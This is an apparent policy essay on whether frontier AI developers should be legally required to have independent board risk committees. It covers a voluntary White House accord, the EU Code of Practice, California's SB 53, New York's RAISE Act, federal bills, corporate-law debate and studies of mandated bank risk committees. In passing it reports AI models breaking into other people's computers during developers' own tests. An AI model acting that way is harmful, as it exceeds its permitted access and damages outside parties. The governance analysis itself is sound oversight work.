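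A signatory that breaks its promise could still face legal trouble. The FTC can sue over deceptive statements, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important. A shareholder bringing an oversight claim in Delaware might also cite the Accord as evidence that the directors knew model safety was central to the business. These arguments would be much stronger against a company that falsely claimed to have a working committee than against one whose committee met late or asked poor questions.

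Reactions to the voluntary approach varied. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Accord only a start, according to Basu. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute considers the Accord in many ways a positive step but thinks it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Rugaber and colleagues quote several academics. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California (USC) saw an attempt to balance regulation with room to innovate, including in safety. Robin Jia, also at USC, doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race among developers.

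According to the same report, the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously committed to them. This makes the Accord less of an advance than it first appears, but it also suggests that a law requiring the same steps would not be very burdensome. The signatories accepted that the steps may one day become law, so it would be awkward for them to oppose a board committee in principle. But they conceded nothing about the committee's membership or powers, and a serious disagreement would probably be about those.

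### The dates set in December

The Accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published some on December 3, 2026, after the companies met with its AI task force, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

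The commitment on the board committee is therefore the weakest on the list. Companies commit to hiring an auditor by December 31, but only to trying to have the committee meet by the end of January. This may be reasonable for companies that need to recruit directors, since it takes time to find people who know the subject and have no ties to the company.

Committees may not have much to review at their first meetings. The internal standards and the first meeting have the same deadline, so a committee could be checking compliance with rules that the company finished that week. Stan also points out that the outside auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor who signs a contract in late December is unlikely to have a serious report ready a month later, and until one arrives the directors will depend on what the company's own staff tell them. The second and third meetings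 will probably be more informative, but they have no set dates.

### The EU's Code of Practice

| Text | Legal force | What it provides for directors |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, fourth layer | Voluntary, without penalties | An independent board committee oversees controls and audits |
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 8.1 | Voluntary to sign, but a recognized way to comply with binding law | A board committee or another independent body oversees systemic risk |
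| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Directors receive whistleblowers' reports every quarter |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Developers describe their own internal governance |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Proposals in Congress | Main provisions concern regulators and companies, not boards |

The EU's AI Act sets rules for companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The companies must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The act does not specify how their boards should be organized.

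The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, is more detailed. Measure 8.1 of its safety and security chapter requires signatories to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the organization. It describes an arrangement that will count as compliance, in which oversight belongs to "a specific committee of the management body in its supervisory function", such as a risk or audit committee, or to one or more other suitable independent bodies. "Management body in its supervisory function" is a standard term in EU banking law for directors when they are supervising managers rather than running the company. Smaller companies may give oversight to a single director.

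The code makes a large exception by allowing another independent body, such as a council or board, in place of a committee. A panel with no company directors might therefore be enough, despite the weaknesses of outside ethics panels. But the exception also lets an unusual company use a body that is more independent than its own board. A signatory can also satisfy the measure with a different arrangement if it can show that responsibilities are clear and suit its structure.

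Below the board, the code is more demanding than the Accord. It recommends that at least one senior executive who does not also run research or product development support and monitor risk management. This role resembles that of a bank's chief risk officer. Another person, such as the head of internal audit, should be responsible for assuring the directors or the other independent body that the process works. Signatories must also give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a safety team cannot test much without it.

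Providers must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign the code, which is voluntary. A provider can rely on the code to show that it meets the act's duties, at least until the EU adopts formal technical standards. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach the act up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A signatory without a board committee does not automatically break the law, but it may have to explain what it does instead.

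The code and the Accord do not have exactly the same supporters. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Measure 8.1. Meta refused to sign the code, which has some legal consequences, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. A year later, Meta's chief executive drafted a pledge with no penalties. The two companies that stayed out of the Accord had already accepted the European version of board oversight.

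### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. The framework must cover, among other topics, "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out its procedures. The law does not define those practices or mention a board committee, so a developer could comply by describing a safety committee made up entirely of executives.

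The law requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If a developer writes a board committee into its framework and the committee never meets, the attorney general could act, even though no law required the company to have the committee. Writing the committee into the framework is probably the easiest way to make the Accord's fourth layer an enforceable promise. But a company can easily escape that promise by amending the framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

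SB 53 has one provision that directly involves the board, in its rules on whistleblowers. A large developer must give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The company must share these reports, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share that report with the person accused.

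These quarterly reports give directors information that executives might prefer to keep from them, as often as a bank's risk committee receives its reports. But the law doesn't require directors to discuss the reports or act on them, and the threshold for reporting is high. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An engineer worried about a sloppy test environment might not have grounds to use the reporting channel until the potential consequences were far more serious.

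New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and lawmakers amended in March 2026, takes effect in January 2027. The amended act closely follows California's and also requires large developers to describe their internal governance practices, but not to set up a board committee. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, who did not have to be directors. The act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. That department also wrote Part 500, which requires boards of financial companies to oversee cybersecurity, so its staff have experience with rules that impose duties on directors, though the act does not spell out any.

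### Bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news outlet Transformer, compares the three major proposals on frontier AI that were before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders.

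These central provisions cover what the government may do and what a company must answer for, but do not regulate how the company organizes its board. They could still change what directors do, because Delaware's oversight duty is strongest where a company can break a specific law. A licensing or liability rule would therefore give directors more reason to set up a monitoring system, and give shareholders stronger grounds to sue if they did not. The sponsors may reasonably think that a board facing those consequences will organize its own oversight. A committee requirement would be more useful in a law like the FRONTIER Act, which would put less direct pressure on developers' conduct.

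### What developers had already put in writing

The best comparison of developers' own governance documents comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues examined the frameworks that twelve developers published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, where companies promised to explain how they would manage severe risks. The researchers scored each document against 65 criteria they drew up based on practice in safety-critical industries. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

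The overall scores were low, ranging from 8 to 35 percent. Some developers lagged behind others, but even a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Companies generally failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, or to say which capabilities would make them pause development. A board committee at such a company would have trouble judging whether an incident had crossed a limit, because the company had not set a clear one.

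Of the twelve companies, only OpenAI, Anthropic and the South Korean internet company Naver earned substantial credit for board-level oversight of risk. The other nine, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, scored 10 percent or less. Those four were among the six companies that promised a board committee in September 2026, yet less than a year earlier their safety frameworks had barely mentioned one.

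The study measured only what companies wrote in their safety frameworks, so a low score does not prove that a board ignored AI risk. Meta, for example, already had a board committee for audit and risk oversight, which may have discussed its models without this being recorded in the framework. Directors at a company with a high score may not have challenged anyone. OpenAI was one of the three companies that described credible arrangements, yet its executives reportedly dismissed safety warnings.

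Since the researchers scored those documents, California has begun requiring large developers to keep and follow a published framework, the European Commission has gained the power to enforce the AI Act against providers of the most capable models, and the four low-scoring signatories have each promised an independent committee. OpenAI has also made commitments about its safety committee to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The next versions of the frameworks from Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI will be an early test of the Accord, because California could enforce a commitment to a committee if it appears in them.

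## Three views on a legal requirement

Six companies have already promised a board committee, so the disagreement is now largely over whether the law should require these companies and other frontier developers to have one. Researchers who study risk governance want AI developers to copy what hazardous industries already do, though few of them have called for a statute. The Trump administration and the companies prefer self-policing, and can cite older corporate law scholarship that is skeptical of mandatory board structures. Other critics think a committee of directors is the wrong safeguard, because directors answer to shareholders while the worst accidents would mostly hurt other people.

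### Requiring a committee

The case for a requirement starts from how poorly AI developers compare with other dangerous businesses. Schuett argues that frontier AI is hard to govern because dangerous capabilities can arise without anyone predicting or noticing them, a developer may be unable to stop a released model from doing harm, and models can spread quickly. Solving these problems will probably take new science. But Schuett adds that developers do not seem to follow established practice in risk governance, which they could fix by copying other companies. Schuett admits that internal audit might not be sufficient, but calls it an "obvious first step".

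Internal auditors could check a developer's risk practices and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance, but this may be because well-run companies are more willing to pay for good auditors. The studies also come from fields such as accounting and computer security, where auditors know reasonably well what a good control looks like.

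Internal auditors usually report to the audit committee, whose members tend to be chosen for their knowledge of accounting. Schuett's argument could easily be extended to support a separate committee with time to read reports about models.

Schuett and six colleagues asked experts about such a committee in a 2023 survey, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most mental work.) They invited 92 experts from AI developers, universities and civil society, and 51 responded. The survey asked how strongly they agreed or disagreed with 50 statements about what developers should do, including that developers should have a board risk committee.

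On average, the experts agreed with all 50 statements, including the one on the committee. Support for some technical measures was nearly unanimous, with 98 percent at least somewhat agreeing that developers should test models for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit them. Respondents at AI developers agreed more strongly, on average, than those at universities and in civil society, so the support did not come only from the industry's critics.

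The survey is still weak evidence for a law. The researchers chose whom to invite, and almost half did not answer. Experts who endorse all 50 suggestions have not said which ten they would keep if they had to choose. It is also easy to agree with a one-sentence description of a committee. Finally, the survey asked what developers should do, not what governments should require them to do.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of what directors would oversee. It comes from SaferAI, which also produced the scores of developers' safety frameworks. Under this framework, a "risk owner" would be personally responsible for managing a particular danger, the board would oversee senior managers' decisions about risk, and auditors would be isolated from peer pressure so that they could challenge decisions.

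All of this depends on the company first setting a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed. One example is a chance of no more than 10 percent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The company then translates the tolerance into paired thresholds, one for danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and one for protection, such as how often containment measures succeed. If the model's hacking score crosses the danger threshold and the containment measures fall short of the matching protection threshold, the company must pause development until it has better controls.

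This would make a director's job much easier. A retired bank executive may be unable to judge whether a model is dangerous, but can ask whether it crossed the threshold and, if so, why work continued. Setting the thresholds is difficult. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts on, for instance, which tasks a model would have to master to add 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company. There is little experience to check such an estimate against, so directors could enforce a precise number that is badly wrong.

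Campos and colleagues want company boards to oversee risk, but think regulators should in principle decide how much risk is acceptable, through a democratic process. They point to aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours. Since AI had no such regulator when they wrote, they asked developers to set and publish their own risk tolerance in the meantime. They found that none had explicitly done so.

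None of these three works argues for a statute requiring a committee. Campos and colleagues would have the state set a limit on risk, but that is a separate matter from how a company organizes its board. In another paper, *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett and several coauthors argued that governments should begin by requiring developers to follow broad safety principles under close supervision, and write more specific rules as regulators learn. Under that approach, a detailed committee rule could be premature, although regulators have much more experience with board committees than with tests for dangerous models.

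The case for requiring a committee, rather than just recommending one, depends on the claim that developers will not set up good committees, or keep them, without a law. There are decent grounds for believing this. A committee that can delay a release puts its company at a disadvantage against rivals whose committees cannot, so each developer has a reason to keep its own committee weak. A law that applied to all developers would reduce this disadvantage. A voluntary committee is also easiest to dissolve when it is most needed, because a board that finds it inconvenient can usually rewrite its charter. Before the Accord, most of the companies that later signed it had barely mentioned board oversight in their safety frameworks.

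Supporters of a requirement can reply to advocates of self-policing that a law need only set a minimum, leaving companies free to do more. To people who would rather rely on regulators, they can reply that risk committees and regulators complement each other. Large banks have both examiners and risk committees, and examiners learn a good deal from the committees' records. If a regulator orders an AI developer to fix a problem, having a few directors responsible for seeing that the company fixes it helps.

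The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that practices from other industries will work as well in AI. Internal audit and board committees developed in businesses that already understood many of the ways they could fail. If AI developers do not yet know what to measure, a legal requirement might give directors regular reports without making anyone safer.

### Leaving it to companies, courts and investors

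President Trump presented the Accord as proof that the industry could govern itself. Basu reported that he compared it to "a constitution" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". On the same day he promised not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution. People who share this outlook worry mainly that a law would slow down a very valuable technology to fix a problem that companies already have reason to fix themselves.

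One argument is that developers will take safety seriously because they need public trust. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence in the technology. The argument is partly right, since a hospital or bank will not knowingly buy a model that breaks into other people's computers, and a developer that neglects safety should therefore lose customers. But the risk of losing customers works best as an incentive when customers can see the failure and tell whose fault it was. It gives a developer less reason to prevent very rare disasters, or accidents that damage the whole industry's reputation, since its competitors would bear part of the harm.

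The more developed case against compulsory board structures comes from corporate law. Roberta Romano of Yale Law School made it in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, a 2005 article about the law that requires listed companies to have independent audit committees. Romano argued that Congress passed the law in a panic after Enron and WorldCom collapsed. Share prices were falling and an election was approaching, so members had little time to debate the governance provisions or desire to oppose them. According to Romano, they adopted proposals that had circulated for years and had little to do with what had gone wrong.

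Romano then checked the provisions against existing research. Sixteen studies had examined whether independent audit committees improved companies' performance or the quality of their accounts, and most did not support the rule that every member must be independent. Some evidence suggested that having a member with financial expertise was more useful. Romano also reviewed 25 studies on the law's ban on buying certain other services from the company's auditor, and 19 of them suggested that the ban addressed a problem that did not exist. Romano concluded that Congress should make such provisions optional, so that each company could decide whether they were worth the cost.

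Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor at UCLA, applied the argument to the next big reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, in *Dodd-Frank: Quack Federal Corporate Governance Round II* (2011). He listed several signs of a bad governance law, including that Congress passes it after an economic shock and amid public anger at business, that it moves power from the states to Washington, that it revives an interest group's old proposal, and that the evidence for it is mixed at best. His main targets were the act's rules on executive pay and shareholder voting, which apply to listed companies in every industry, rather than the risk committee it requires at large banks.

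A federal law requiring AI developers to have a risk committee would show several of these signs. It would follow a series of alarming incidents, override the choice Delaware leaves to directors, and borrow a structure that already existed for other purposes. Still, most of Bainbridge's signs concern how a law came about. A legislature can adopt a sensible rule in a hurry, so evidence of whether the rule works should count for much more than the circumstances in which Congress passed it.

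In *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance* (2007), Robert Prentice and David Spence of the University of Texas argued that Romano's survey of the research was incomplete, and that the wider literature, including newer studies, gave the law's main provisions considerable support. The older studies are limited as evidence for either side because they compare companies from before 2002, when companies had more freedom in choosing who sat on their audit committees. Such comparisons do not show what happens when a law forces reluctant companies to change.

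John Coffee of Columbia Law School answered the point about panic in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). He argued that reform fails in ordinary times because companies are well organized and investors are scattered. A crisis briefly removes that advantage, so legislators who wait for a calm moment may never act. Once public attention fades, industry lobbies to weaken any law that passed. American bank regulators recently loosened governance rules, which fits Coffee's account but also fits their own explanation that some of the rules had been wasteful. Romano later accepted that legislating after crises was hard to avoid, and proposed that such laws should expire unless Congress renewed them after a review. This is a good compromise for AI, where any rule written in 2027 may look out of date by 2030.

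Opponents of a mandate expect courts to punish directors who ignore central risks, and investors to judge the arrangements that companies disclose. Neither check is very strong at present. Lawyers at Akerman, writing in Law360, think earlier oversight cases provide a blueprint for judging AI governance, but Delaware's courts have not yet used it. Disclosure rules for listed companies would not cover OpenAI for now. According to Basu, Sam Altman said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

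Bainbridge does not want courts to go much further. In *Caremark and Enterprise Risk Management* (2009), he accepted that the duty of oversight could cover risk management, but warned that taking risks and managing them are intertwined. If a bank loses money on mortgages, it is hard to tell whether its controls failed or it made a reasonable bet that went wrong, so a judge who blames the controls may really be punishing the bet. The same could happen when an AI developer releases a model after serious debate. If Bainbridge is right, courts can penalize a board for having no oversight system, but they should rarely judge how good the system is.

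*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes something between a mandate and self-policing. The government would license private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to join would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. Several certifiers could compete on cost and methods, with safeguards to stop them from competing by being lenient.

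Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. Developers update models almost weekly, and a legal threshold that covers only the best models today will soon cover small companies' models that are far behind the best. Ball would therefore regulate companies rather than individual models, examining their research practices, internal processes and general approach to safety. This could suit supporters of a risk committee, since a company's internal processes include its board. A certifier could ask for a committee at one developer and accept a different arrangement at another, which would be harder under a uniform law.

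Ball's scheme would protect developers from lawsuits over misuse by customers. It would not obviously shield a developer whose model broke into someone's computers during the developer's own tests, so the recent incidents would still expose companies to claims. Because the scheme is voluntary, the most careless developer may not join. Ball's answer is to make the legal protection valuable enough to attract companies, which requires a real threat of liability without it.

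People who favor self-policing can reply to the risk-governance researchers that the companies have already agreed to a committee. Trying different arrangements for a few years would show which ones work, whereas a statute might commit every developer to a structure designed for banks. This reply depends on outsiders seeing the results. The Accord does not require committees to publish anything, so companies could try six arrangements without anyone else learning much from them.

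### Relying on someone other than directors

John Armour of Oxford and Jeffrey Gordon of Columbia raised a deeper objection in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (2014). Corporate law usually lets directors focus on shareholders' interests, on the assumption that other laws will make the company pay for any harm to outsiders. Armour and Gordon argued that this assumption fails for the largest financial firms, because their products change faster than regulators can follow and most of the damage from a collapse falls on the rest of the economy. Directors who loyally pursue a high share price will then take more risk than society should want.

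An invented example shows why a better committee would not solve this problem. Suppose an AI developer is worth $500 billion. Releasing a new model would add $10 billion to its value but have a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that does $2 trillion of damage to other people. Shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so the accident costs them an expected $5 billion (1 percent of $500 billion), and the release leaves them about $5 billion ahead. The total expected damage is $20 billion, twice what the release would earn. A risk committee with perfect information and complete loyalty to shareholders would still approve the release.

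The conflict is plausible even if the numbers are invented. According to a Reuters report that Basu cites, Anthropic used its prospectus to lay out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and to warn that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Those risks fall on everyone, including people who own no shares and so would not gain from that valuation.

Armour and Gordon noted that shareholders differ. A pension fund that owns a little of every company would lose heavily in a general crisis, even if one bank's gamble paid off for a while. Such a fund should prefer more caution than would maximize the bank's share price. This preference restrains an AI developer less when founders hold most of the votes, because founders usually have much of their wealth in one company. The public benefit form at Anthropic and OpenAI lets directors be more cautious than shareholders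 might like, but members of the public who suffer harm cannot force them to be.

Armour and Gordon proposed changing directors' incentives by exposing directors and officers of systemically important financial firms to personal liability under a stricter standard than the business judgment rule. That would make a risk committee more cautious without new committee rules. It might also deter good candidates, as William Allen feared when he defended making oversight claims hard to win. This would be an especially serious problem in AI, where few people have the right expertise.

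Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, applied similar doubts to AI developers in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, a December 2023 article for Harvard Business Review. OpenAI's nonprofit board had just dismissed Sam Altman and reinstated him within days. Tallarita argued that society cannot rely on traditional corporate governance to protect it, and that even inventive structures will struggle to control the profit motive. He also distinguished independence from social purpose. A director with no ties to managers may care only about the share price, so the stock exchanges' tests of independence do not identify people who will protect the public.

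Tallarita's point about "cognitive distance" bears on who should sit on a risk committee. Directors who think exactly like the managers will not challenge them, but those who see the technology in completely different terms may be unable to work with them. Tallarita thought companies needed a balance between the two, and that corporate governance should try to align profit and safety where it can. In the podcast *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10* (Frazier, 2026), he discussed what would make a company's commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. He and the host, Kevin Frazier, considered Anthropic's use of trustees with no financial stake in the company, an attempt to put some power outside shareholders' control.

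Other critics want the state to hold the outside power. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center responded to the Accord by calling for liability and regulation. A month earlier, he had argued in an interview, *Harvard Expert* (Farrar, 2026), that governments should regulate AI like any other technology and not passively accept it as inevitable. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, said before the Accord that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate". It wants the government to evaluate the most powerful models before release and compares this to the oversight of aviation, medicines and nuclear power.

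In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that the Accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The criticism applies well to the fourth layer, since the company decides what its committee may do. But it is mainly an argument against letting companies write the rules, and a statute that set the committee's powers would partly answer it. Pascal and the Future of Life Institute do not object to board committees either, but they want protection that would still work if a committee failed.

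The outside auditors who report to the committee may also be less independent than they sound. Avani Desai pointed out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the Accord does not define who may assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow set of questions and receive a favorable report. Its directors might then believe that the auditors covered everything important. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and independent checks on the assessors' work. Her company sells AI assurance and would probably gain from such rules, but the Accord's text clearly has the gap she identifies.

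The alternatives to a committee also have problems. Liability has the same limit as in the $500 billion example, because a court cannot collect more than a company and its insurers can pay. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, suggested a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts could award punitive damages in smaller cases where the accident showed that the developer had risked something far worse. Companies would then pay for the risk before any catastrophe happened. This would work only if smaller accidents gave warning of larger ones and juries could estimate a risk that experts dispute.

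A regulator can stop a release without considering whether shareholders would benefit. This is its main advantage over a committee whose members owe their seats to those shareholders. But the regulator needs to understand the models, and much of the expertise and computing power belongs to the companies. It can also come under political pressure to go easy on a favored industry. A developer's own directors have earlier access to staff and test results, so neither body can substitute for the other. If a country can manage only one, the regulator addresses the conflict of interest more directly.

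### Where the views part

Part of the disagreement is about whether requiring a risk committee reduces risk at all. Romano objected that Congress had imposed a structure without evidence that it worked. The comparison with banks supports a requirement for AI developers only if risk committees made banks safer. Better results at banks with committees would not prove this, since cautious banks may have been more likely to set them up. If requiring committees did not make banks safer, supporters would need to explain why it would work for AI developers.

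Directors may also not understand the technology well enough to challenge the people who build it. The thresholds that Campos and colleagues propose would help, but only if somebody else can set them properly. Otherwise, directors would have to rely on the managers they are supposed to check, and adding one expert to the committee might help only a little.

Even directors who understand the reports may not change what the company does. A company can comply with a law by appointing agreeable people, holding four meetings and recording that they discussed safety. Advocates of self-policing worry that a mandate would encourage this. But a voluntary committee can be just as ineffective, and a legal duty at least requires a reluctant company to keep records that an inspector can read. The most relevant evidence would come from companies that were forced to create a safety or privacy committee,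 especially if outsiders could observe how managers behaved afterward.

The last dispute is over the committee's power. Supporters of a requirement tend to emphasize information, because directors cannot act on a warning they never receive. Armour and Gordon's argument implies that informed directors may still approve a dangerous release if it benefits shareholders. A committee could address that problem only if it had the authority to stop the release, a duty to consider people outside the company, and members whom a controlling shareholder could not simply replace. Otherwise, a law might ensure that directors hear about a serious danger but leave the decision to people who profit from ignoring it.

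## Did required risk committees make banks safer?

In 2010, Congress required large listed banks to have risk committees. Many already had one, and the rest had to create one. Researchers have compared the two groups and found no evidence that the law made the banks that had to create a committee safer. Banks that had chosen to have one did better on some measures, mainly where its members had experience with risk, but careful banks may be more likely to appoint such people.

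This weakens the case for requiring committees at AI developers, though less than it might seem. The researchers had only a few reluctant banks to study, and they measured everyday financial risk, not disasters.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

A bank whose directors worry about losses may set up a risk committee, hire a strong chief risk officer and lend cautiously. If that bank comes through a crisis well, the committee may not be the reason. Economists call this the selection problem, and it can also make committees look less effective than they are. A bank that trades complicated derivatives needs a committee more than a plain lender does, so banks with committees could look riskier even if every committee made its bank safer.

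Researchers can avoid this problem when a law requires some banks to have a risk committee. Suppose they score each bank's risk, with higher scores meaning more danger. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Group | Score before the law | Score after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks that had to add a committee | 40 | 28 | −12 |
| Banks that already had one | 30 | 20 | −10 |

The new committees account for only 2 points of the fall in risk at banks that had to add one. Those banks became 12 points safer after the law, but banks that already had a committee also became 10 points safer, so something else, such as the end of a financial crisis, probably explains most of the improvement in both groups. Comparing the two groups before the law would also overstate the effect, suggesting that a committee lowers risk by 10 points.

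This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if Congress had done nothing. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in the years before the law.

### Banks with strong risk management before the crisis

The most encouraging study looked at banks that had chosen for themselves how to organize risk management. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) gathered information by hand on the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies. They built an index from six features of the chief risk officer and the board's risk committee, including how often the committee met and whether its members had financial experience.

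According to the final 2013 version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, a measure of how far a bank's shares fall on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year, about a dozen days. Between 1995 and 2010, a bank with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk and higher profits the next.

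The index measures how strong a bank's risk management was, not whether it had a risk committee. Ellul and Yerramilli counted any board committee that dealt with risk, including a combined audit and risk committee, so every bank in their sample had a risk committee by their definition. They tried to address the selection problem, for instance by using changes at similar banks to predict changes in a bank's own score. That helps, but the banks still chose how much to invest in risk management, and similar banks may change their lending and their controls at the same time.

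Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied up to 372 US banks in 2007 and 2008. Banks performed better when the chief risk officer reported directly to the board, but having a risk committee made no difference. The first finding supports giving the officer a route to the directors, as Regulation YY does for large US banks. But the study measured performance by share returns and return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' investment), which don't show whether a bank was less dangerous to everyone else. Banks whose risk officers report directly to the board are also likely to be unusual in other ways, which could explain their better performance.

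Two other studies cast doubt on the idea that a board that is good by the usual standards makes a bank safe. In *The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (2012), Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz compared the share returns of large banks in many countries from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose boards rated well on standard measures of serving shareholders did worse than others, probably because these boards had backed risks that looked profitable for shareholders at the time. This fits Armour and Gordon's argument that loyal directors will accept more risk than society should want. Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson found in 2014 that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and performed worse during it; experts may understand a risk well and still want to take it.

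After the crisis, regulators pressed banks to define their risk appetite more formally. *Risk governance*, a study from Cranfield University, found that US bank holding companies whose boards adopted such practices performed markedly better. This partly supports the thresholds that Campos and colleagues propose for AI developers, since it suggests that a board's risk practices matter more than its committee structure. But the finding is a correlation, and well-run banks may have been more likely to adopt the practices.

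### What happened when Congress required committees

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) is the most direct test of the requirement. It covers 94 listed US banks from 2005 to 2015. Of these, 52 had more than $10 billion in assets both when Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act and when regulators determined which banks had to comply. In 2010, 38 of the 52 already had a risk committee and 14 did not. The researchers compared how risk changed in these two groups, excluding the years when the 14 were preparing to comply.

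Their main measure was volatility, or how much a bank's share price moves from day to day. Volatility fell sharply in both groups after 2010. It fell slightly more at banks that already had a committee, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, even after the researchers adjusted for profits, funding, loans and executive pay. The result was the same for tail risk and in a stricter test that counted only committees that were separate from other committees, had an independent chair and met at least quarterly. Another measure, an estimate of each bank's chance of defaulting within a year, showed an effect in only some versions of the analysis.

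The comparison is flawed because risk rose more during the crisis at the banks that already had committees, although the two groups had moved together before it. Risk at these banks therefore had further to fall afterward, which could hide a benefit at the 14 others. Leaving out 2008 and 2009 should reduce this problem, and the researchers still found no effect on volatility when they did so.

The researchers also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it. A bank with $11 billion in assets is much like one with $9 billion, except that the law applied only to the larger one. Among banks with $3 billion to $17 billion in assets, they found no significant drop in risk at the threshold. In the final version of the study, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2024) again found no evidence that the committees affected risk.

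Banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer became more volatile, by about 23 percent of the typical level, than banks that already had one. Only four banks had to appoint one, so this may well be a fluke. But Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin had similarly found in 2017 that banks used more risky derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer. They suggested that managers felt freer to take risks once someone else was responsible for managing them. An AI developer's engineers could easily react to a new safety committee in the same way.

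Fourteen banks are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The Dodd-Frank Act also introduced stress tests and trading limits at about the same time, and the comparison removes their effect only if they affected both groups equally. Still, if required committees had made banks much safer, some clear sign of it should have appeared.

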